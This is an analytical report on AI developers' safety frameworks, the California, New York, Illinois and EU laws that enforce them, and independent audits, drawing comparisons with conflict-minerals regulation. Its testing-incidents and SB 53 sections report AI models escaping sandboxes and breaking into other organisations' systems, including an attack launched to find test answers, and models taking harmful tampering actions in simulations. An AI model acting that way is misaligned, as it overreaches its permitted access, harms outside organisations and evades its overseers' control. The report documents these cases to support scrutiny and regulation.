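Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns AI that speeds up AI development. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach twice its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady rate of progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help.

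METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received confidential data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but questioned the company's view of whether they had crossed its early warning threshold. METR thought it plausible that they already had.

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. A document on the company's newest model, dated 9 November, stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

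Both statements can be true, but together they reveal a gap in the policy. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a particular model has crossed the threshold. If only the company's expected progress has crossed it, Anthropic could arguably have passed its most serious threshold without being required to get a review. METR was already reviewing its work, which is to Anthropic's credit, but a later management could read the policy more narrowly.

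On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company's next model would slip to January and that more than 100 staff would move to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes a delay in training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release. Both accounts could be correct if the delay in training pushed back the release.

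Anthropic's pause on releasing its next model is the best evidence so far that a developer will hold back a product for safety reasons, but it is weaker evidence that the framework caused the pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral", and calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates, so outside pressure may have mattered as much as the policy. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which does not support the idea that investors always punish caution, though one day's trading does not prove much.

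### Scores and kept promises

Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in late 2025. They used 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs the process. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company had quantified the risk it would accept or specified the level of AI capability at which it would pause development.

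The standard is strict because it comes from fields with decades of accident data. A score of 35% does not mean that a company is 35% safe. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and Google DeepMind's latest version. The 52% is more useful, because it shows how much companies could improve just by copying each other.

Scores for a document do not show whether the company follows it. The nearest thing to a test of that is a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, who checked 16 companies against eight promises they had made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was 53% overall and 17% for protecting models from theft. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would have scored badly. The promises also overlap only partly with the frameworks.

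Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short in the first year on its policy's update page. It finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of other tests, changed one set of tasks without updating the policy, and did not design some tests to provide the safety margin it had promised. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, which seems right. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval from three months to six, and it replaced the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement. Both changes have a technical justification, but a company that assesses its own compliance will always be tempted to respond to a missed target by loosening it.

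### The 2026 testing incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. It later found a fourth case. An outside contractor had built all four tests, which were connected to the internet because of a set-up mistake. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three.

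| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents, which it found last |
| April | The earliest of the other three |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its own incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its search and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies the contractor and the affected organisations |
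| 30 July | It publishes an account |
| August | It finds the January incident |
| September | It publishes a fuller assessment covering all four |

Anthropic's framework required very little of this. It has no threshold for cyberattacks and no deadline for reporting an incident or telling the victims. Its section on misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, covers sabotage that could make a global catastrophe more likely. These incidents were far less serious. The closest requirement was that Anthropic describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards in the next Risk Report. OpenAI and Google DeepMind track cyber abilities, but mainly to stop customers from misusing them. In these incidents, the developers were running or commissioning the tests, with the usual safeguards deliberately turned off.

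After finding the first three cases, Anthropic took three days to notify those affected and six to publish, faster than many laws would require. But it had taken months to notice the cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organisations it could reach had not noticed either, and it was still trying to contact the third. Anthropic might have started its search much later without OpenAI's disclosure.

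In September Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation of the incidents. It had described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that they were in a simulation. It now concluded that the models had discounted good evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

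Outside scrutiny helped Anthropic correct its account. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the January case, which staff found only while gathering material for METR to examine. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several changes Anthropic had made by the end of August. A monitor now blocks a model as soon as it tries to leave a test, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Outside testers must now commit to rules on isolation, monitoring and the limits of each exercise. This requirement closely resembles the OECD's first step for minerals, in which companies write their standards into supplier contracts. Anthropic had strengthened its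 internal security that spring but, by its own account, had overlooked tests, "third-party evaluations above all".

In August Anthropic also raised its risk rating for models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). In a simulated version of the worst case, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still a high rate for models that had passed the company's checks before release.

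Anthropic informed the organisations whose systems the models entered and offered to help repair the damage, much as the OECD's AI guidance recommends. Its safety framework did not require it to do either, so the outcome for those organisations depended on Anthropic's goodwill.

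## Laws that make AI developers publish their safety frameworks

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. In both states, developers write these frameworks themselves. The EU gained the power to enforce its rules for the most advanced models in August 2026.

California appears not to have fined anyone under its law in the first year. The law probably did not even require OpenAI to report that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and the officials who responded to that incident have relied mostly on older consumer and privacy laws.

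### What the three regimes require

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It covers "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

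Suppose a developer's new model comes close to the company's threshold for biological weapons. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results by the day it releases the model. It may redact trade secrets or dangerous details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. If it later raises the threshold, it has 30 days to publish the change and a justification. If it releases the model without the safeguards its framework promised, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million.

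New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, from the New York State Senate (2026), copies most of SB 53. One addition is that a developer must describe its approach "in detail". New York is also creating an office, paid for by the developers, that can write further rules.

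The amendment cut New York's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Earlier drafts had also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers.

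The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* or by other means. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a "state-of-the-art" framework with criteria for acceptable risk and a forecast of when the developer's models will reach the next level of danger. At least once a year, the developer must review whether it followed the framework and record any failures.

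The Code mainly requires developers to report to a regulator. They must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
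| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of the most advanced models |
| Published | Framework, and risk summaries for new models | The same, with the framework "in detail" | Summaries, in some cases |
| Sent to an authority | Summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months | The same, plus a statement of who owns the company | Full framework and reports on each model |
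| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who checks the content | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | The AI Office, which can demand information and access to models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

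Developers who follow the Code must update the authorities every four weeks until an incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days (Future of Life Institute, 2025). According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

California's SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million, which is small for the companies it covers. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.2% of a year's sales, and the cap stays the same however large the company grows. The penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller company with a frontier model breaks the law if it hides a serious incident, but SB 53 sets no fine for it.

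### SB 53 and the minerals rule

| | US minerals rule | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | About 1,000 companies that report to the SEC and need 3TG for their products | A small number of large AI developers |
| On what | Where the metals came from and how the company tried to find out | Dangerous abilities in the developer's own models, and its safeguards |
| To whom | The SEC and the public | The public, with incidents and internal risks going confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
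| Against which standard | A recognised framework, nearly always the OECD's | The developer's own framework |
| Penalty for a false report | The SEC can take action | Up to $1 million, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
| Penalty for an empty report | None, if the company made a reasonable inquiry and could not find out | Up to $1 million for leaving out a required topic, but possibly nothing for covering it vaguely |

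SB 53 is stricter about conduct than the conflict minerals rule, which a company can satisfy by reporting honestly. An AI developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law even if it admits doing so, and the admission would help the attorney general prove the violation.

The minerals rule has the better standard because an outside body wrote it, and a company cannot amend it when it expects difficulty complying. Its filings are also easier to compare. Every company uses the same form and the same public database, which let economists count certified smelters across hundreds of companies. AI developers design their own documents and publish them on their own websites, so a similar study would take far more work.

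### Whether vague promises are safer

One developer might write, "We will not release a model above this threshold until outside experts have failed to break its safeguards for 30 days," while another writes, "We will apply safeguards we consider appropriate." If both release a dangerous model after a week of testing, only the first has clearly violated SB 53. A company lawyer who notices this will recommend the vaguer wording.

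The only public dispute over compliance so far supports this worry. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

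OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to act independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office declined to comment.

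OpenAI may have always intended this reading, but it published the clarification alongside the model whose release depended on it, when a company has the most reason to read its promises narrowly. Courts often interpret ambiguous contracts against the party that wrote them. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, and adding one would remove much of the advantage of unclear drafting.

Developers can also keep their boldest promises out of the enforceable document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. So it is unclear whether breaking that policy would violate SB 53, although a false public statement about catastrophic risk would.

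It is harder to show that SB 53 has made any framework vaguer. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, but it blamed competition, and the promise was in its voluntary policy. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had already loosened parts of their frameworks in 2025. A $1 million penalty is also unlikely to make a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars rewrite its safety policy, or obey it.

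Supporters of these laws reply that a public, enforceable text sets a minimum that later rules can build on. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls SB 53 "a critical first step" that will produce evidence for later policy. Its contributors are not entirely detached, since Ziosi helped write the EU Code and another has since joined the California office that receives the reports.

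The reply is valid but incomplete. Before 2026 a developer could delete a promise without telling anyone, but now it has to publish and justify any material change to its framework. Employees who work on these risks are also legally protected if they report violations to the attorney general. The Midas Project could allege a legal violation only because it had a published framework to cite and a law made that framework binding.

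But someone has to build on these laws. The conflict minerals rule was also a first step, and officials spent the following decade weakening it. New York is better prepared than California because its new office can demand more information without waiting for the legislature. The office could also cite the words "in detail" in New York's law to reject an empty framework, much as a French court found La Poste's risk map too general. California's attorney general could try a similar argument, since SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds, but the wording of SB 53 supports it less clearly.

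The EU Code deals with vagueness most directly. A signatory has to justify its criteria for acceptable risk and keep its framework up to date with the state of the art, so a framework that promises too little can itself fall short of the Code. Enforcing this depends on the AI Office being willing to tell a large American company that its framework is not good enough.

### The first year under SB 53

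Formal compliance looks good. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have public frameworks, which they revised or added to in 2026. This is weak evidence that the law had an effect, because all three published frameworks before it existed.

The confidential part of the system is almost impossible to judge. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first annual report on incidents until January 2027, and that report will be anonymised. Nobody appears to have published a count of redactions, so it is unclear how much developers withhold.

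The biggest test of these laws came in July, when OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox during testing and broke into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in OpenAI's own systems, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face after inferring that it might hold the test answers. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

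KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, because the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes this kind of test. OpenAI's grounds for not reporting are a little weaker than that summary suggests. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, when this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes such deception only in tests designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

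OpenAI could still argue that exploiting a software flaw is not deception, and it would probably win. If so, California's law on catastrophic AI risk does not require a developer to report that its models escaped and attacked another company. OpenAI told the public anyway, and says it also contacted law enforcement.

New York's original bill would have handled this better. It covered incidents that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a model escaping or acting without a user's request. A spokesman for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm. The amended act uses California's narrower definition, so New York's faster deadline now applies to a much shorter list of incidents.

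Shorter reporting deadlines also do little if a developer is not monitoring for incidents. California's 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic took seven months to discover its January 2026 incident, so even a 24-hour deadline would not have started until August.

Europe has a similar gap. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the duty to report incidents depends on how officials read one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this, and recommends reading the definition in line with the law's purpose.

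Officials responded to the Hugging Face attack mostly through other laws. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts cited consumer protection and data privacy statutes in asking OpenAI to preserve its records and stop the tests until it could run them safely. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites POLITICO. Bonta has some unusual leverage because OpenAI accepted binding security commitments in 2025 in return for approval of its restructuring.

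Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The simplest fix would be to add unauthorised access to other people's systems to the list of reportable incidents, whether or not anyone is injured.

### Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so investors can now sue it over misleading statements about safety. Someone who bought shares in the offering can sue if the offering documents contained an important false statement or misleading omission, without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive. For later statements, such as a Risk Report, investors generally have to show that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it.

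The sums are much larger than under SB 53. Suppose Anthropic reported that its biological weapons filters covered every user, its staff knew this was false, and the share price fell 5% when the truth came out. Shareholders would lose almost $90 billion, based on the valuation of about $1.75 trillion that the Associated Press reported after the first day of trading. They could not recover all of that, but even a small part would far exceed California's $1 million.

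The listing may already have produced some useful disclosure, since Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. A company preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to mention anything it might later be accused of hiding.

Securities law protects investors, though, whose interests can differ from the public's. If Anthropic hid a model's dangerous ability and its share price did not fall when this came out, investors would have no losses to sue over, however many other people were at risk. American courts also tend to dismiss claims over general statements such as "we take safety seriously", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. That gives Anthropic another reason to avoid precise promises.

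### The nonprofits' suit

Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. According to Claims Journal (November 2026), the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

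California's unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can win an order requiring a business to stop a practice or return money, but not damages. They must have lost money or property themselves, although California's highest court has accepted that a nonprofit can meet this test if it spent resources responding to the practice.

A judge is unlikely to halt an entire industry on this basis. California's legislature considered catastrophic AI risk in 2025 and chose to require disclosure rather than impose a ban. The companies will argue that a court should not overrule that choice. The plaintiffs can answer that SB 53 explicitly preserves other legal duties and remedies.

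A nonprofit might do better with a narrower suit asking a judge to make a developer follow its own framework. Because the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" practices, plaintiffs can often use it to enforce another statute that gives them no right to sue. Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. The statute provides for court orders to protect whistleblowers, but neither authorises nor rules out orders to enforce a framework. This use of the unfair competition law is untested, and the developer would argue that the legislature meant to leave all enforcement to the state.

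Like Congo's complaints against Apple, the suit uses companies' public statements against them. Congo objected that Apple's statements were too reassuring, but the nonprofits are suing partly because the AI companies' leaders spoke frankly about the danger. If the nonprofits win, other executives will probably stop giving such warnings.

### Free speech

A court struck down the conflict minerals rule's product label requirement on free-speech grounds. SB 53 requires no such label and lets developers choose their own words, so the argument that succeeded against the label does not directly apply.

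Two later rulings are a bigger threat to these laws. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California found that two other state laws probably violated the First Amendment. The law in X Corp. v. Bonta made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The law in NetChoice v. Bonta made online businesses assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content.

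A developer could argue that SB 53 is similar because it requires developers to publish an opinion on a disputed question, whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe. California would reply that both earlier laws concerned lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns weapons, crimes and loss of control. That difference is substantial, but the developer could respond that a model that helps with a weapon does so by producing text.

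Some of these duties are more open to legal challenge than others. Courts usually allow governments to require businesses to disclose facts, such as whether an incident happened, what a test found and whether an outside evaluator took part. The developer's account of which abilities are dangerous, and its justification for changing its mind, look more like opinion. If a court struck down the duties to publish these, the rest of SB 53 would survive, as the rest of the minerals rule did, because the law provides that its parts can stand separately. But the state could no longer require developers to publish their thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the test results would mean much less without them.

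No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 on free speech grounds, but one could. In December 2025, xAI sued partly on those grounds over a different California law, which requires summaries of training data. That month, President Trump also signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally force AI developers to disclose information.

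### Federal pre-emption

A federal law could override SB 53, but as of early December 2026 none does. The same executive order tried to discourage state AI laws, but a president cannot repeal them by order. The privacy group EPIC argues that federal agencies cannot either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Congress could override state laws on AI development. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, it would require audits of four leading developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

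OpenAI proposed a different bargain that same week, which it called "reverse federalism". Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and stop states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). This would extend the duties nationwide, and OpenAI's willingness to accept them suggests they are not very burdensome. The proposal would also prevent states from improving the definition of an incident or raising the fines.

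*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the November elections made a federal standard more likely but did not end the differences between states. Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. A federal law that required developers to publish a framework but not to comply with it would override SB 53's main advantage over the minerals rule, which is that developers must follow the frameworks they publish.

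## Independent audits of AI developers

Neither California nor New York has arranged for anyone to check whether AI developers follow their own safety frameworks. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Until then, outside checks in the United States depend mostly on what each developer agrees to.

These voluntary checks have found mistakes, and outsiders now see a good deal of unpublished evidence. But the developer still decides who checks it and on what terms. An experiment with factories in India showed that audits can be very unreliable under that arrangement, and that they improve greatly when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

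### Evaluations, reviews and audits

People use "audit" to mean three things. An external evaluation tests a model. A report review examines whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusions about risk. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what it promised in its framework, and is the closest of the three to a smelter audit.

| | External evaluation | Report review | Compliance audit |
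|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it in late 2026 | METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and commercial firms | Mainly METR | Nobody routinely |
| Who pays | Donors, taxpayers or the developer | Mainly donors | The developer, under the Illinois law |
| Access | The model, sometimes before release | The unredacted report, some internal documents and answers to questions | "All materials reasonably necessary", under the Illinois law |
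| Time | Usually days or weeks | About seven weeks in the example below | No set length, but once a year in Illinois |
| What the public sees | Often a summary in the developer's own documents | The review, once the developer has cleared it | A redacted report, in Illinois |

External evaluations are the most common kind of independent audit. METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, and Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests for dangers such as models helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Commercial security firms usually charge the developer for their work. METR has long declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models. Tech Policy Press calls the current way of funding independent assessments unsustainable.

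Reviews of developers' risk reports are newer. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted text for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and again for another review in March 2026 (METR, 2026).

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used testing and review to examine the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could act against those companies. With the companies' permission, METR tested internal models and could read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but METR says the companies had no editorial control.

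No developer appears to have published a full compliance audit, though Anthropic has promised a yearly check of its procedures. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review for the August 2026 Risk Report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### METR's review of Anthropic's February report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined whether the evidence supported this conclusion.

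Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR saw the survey questions, details of how Anthropic followed up with staff, an internal review of the Risk Report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring of its own research speed. METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review, along with five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public document.

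METR found several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought there was a 40% chance would have chosen it, and 40% is far from a very low risk.
- Five of the 16 staff first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the people whose answers suggested low risk, and reported afterwards that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.
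- One of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to rule the danger in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research. METR also objected to this reasoning, because AI could speed up progress dramatically while humans still chose the research direction.

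METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied heavily on its own tests of Opus 4.6, and on the public having used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A reviewer who couldn't test the model would have had to choose between trusting the company and rejecting a conclusion that was probably right.

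The review began on 6 March. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two final versions on 27 April. The original version covered the Risk Report as Anthropic had written it, and the updated version assumed that Anthropic would correct the survey result. In May, METR published both and recommended the original. This was a good decision because someone who read only the updated version could easily miss that Anthropic had made the mistake.

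METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have redacted sensitive details or vetoed the review entirely, but it did neither. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

The review came too late to affect the model's release. It may have influenced later reports, since METR recommended larger surveys, neutral wording and an answer option for risks below 1%. But the underlying disagreement continued, and in November METR again questioned Anthropic's judgement about automated research.

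### What the law requires

The Illinois law, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. It otherwise closely follows the California and New York laws, which don't require audits but do require developers to describe how they use outside assessors. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on New York's law, objects that this leaves outside assessment almost entirely up to developers.

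The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have expertise in frontier AI safety and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

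The developer has to follow its own framework, so the auditor should catch a failure to do so. But the auditor checks compliance and has no clear power to call a vague framework inadequate. The audit also covers only the section of the act on frameworks and risk reports. The duty to report serious incidents is in a separate section, so an auditor may never check whether the developer reported them.

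The EU's Code of Practice requires outside evaluation of the model itself in some cases. A signatory can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could apply often. The European policy group interface argues for broader external assessment, noting that the EU already requires outside checks on syringes, boilers and very large online platforms.

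### Proposals and promises in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed a White House accord that included independent audits. The accord appears to be morally rather than legally binding (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They have set no date for the auditors to finish. The internal standards for safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before there are any standards to check.

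Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors, but the question is a good one. Three states have begun to answer it, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California will develop standards for auditors and allow only those on a state register to audit AI, Virginia is studying a licensing system, and Illinois has an audit requirement.

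CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports mandatory outside audits. The Assure Act, a new California bill, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and cover more companies than the current law, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

The most detailed plan is from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). AVERI and its co-authors propose four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At higher levels, the auditor sees more and can be more confident in the result.

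- Level 1 takes a few weeks and covers one AI system. The auditor can query several versions of the model and sees a limited amount of unpublished information.
- Level 2 takes months and covers the company's practices as well. The auditor gets partial access to the inner workings of its main systems, can switch off safeguards, reads unredacted safety documents and samples of training records, and interviews staff in several departments.
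- The top levels are for situations where much more depends on the answer. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) describe the scale as reaching "treaty-grade verification", which governments might need before trusting each other's claims.

AVERI and its co-authors recommend Level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI. METR's review of Anthropic is hard to place on the scale because it took longer than a typical Level 1 audit and drew on internal documents, but covered only one section of one report.

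The levels would help customers and regulators judge how much to rely on an audit. A company can now call either a week of testing or a year-long investigation an "independent audit". The Decoder suggests that business customers and insurers could demand audits even if governments do not, much as big electronics companies pushed smelters to get certified. But the levels do not specify who chooses the auditor, which mattered a great deal in Gujarat.

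### Factories in Gujarat

Since 1996, the more polluting plants in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed certificates, which they could lose for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, about $480, for work that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

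Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly selected about half for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
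- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. When the colleges measured a sample of these plants, 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this to about 5%.

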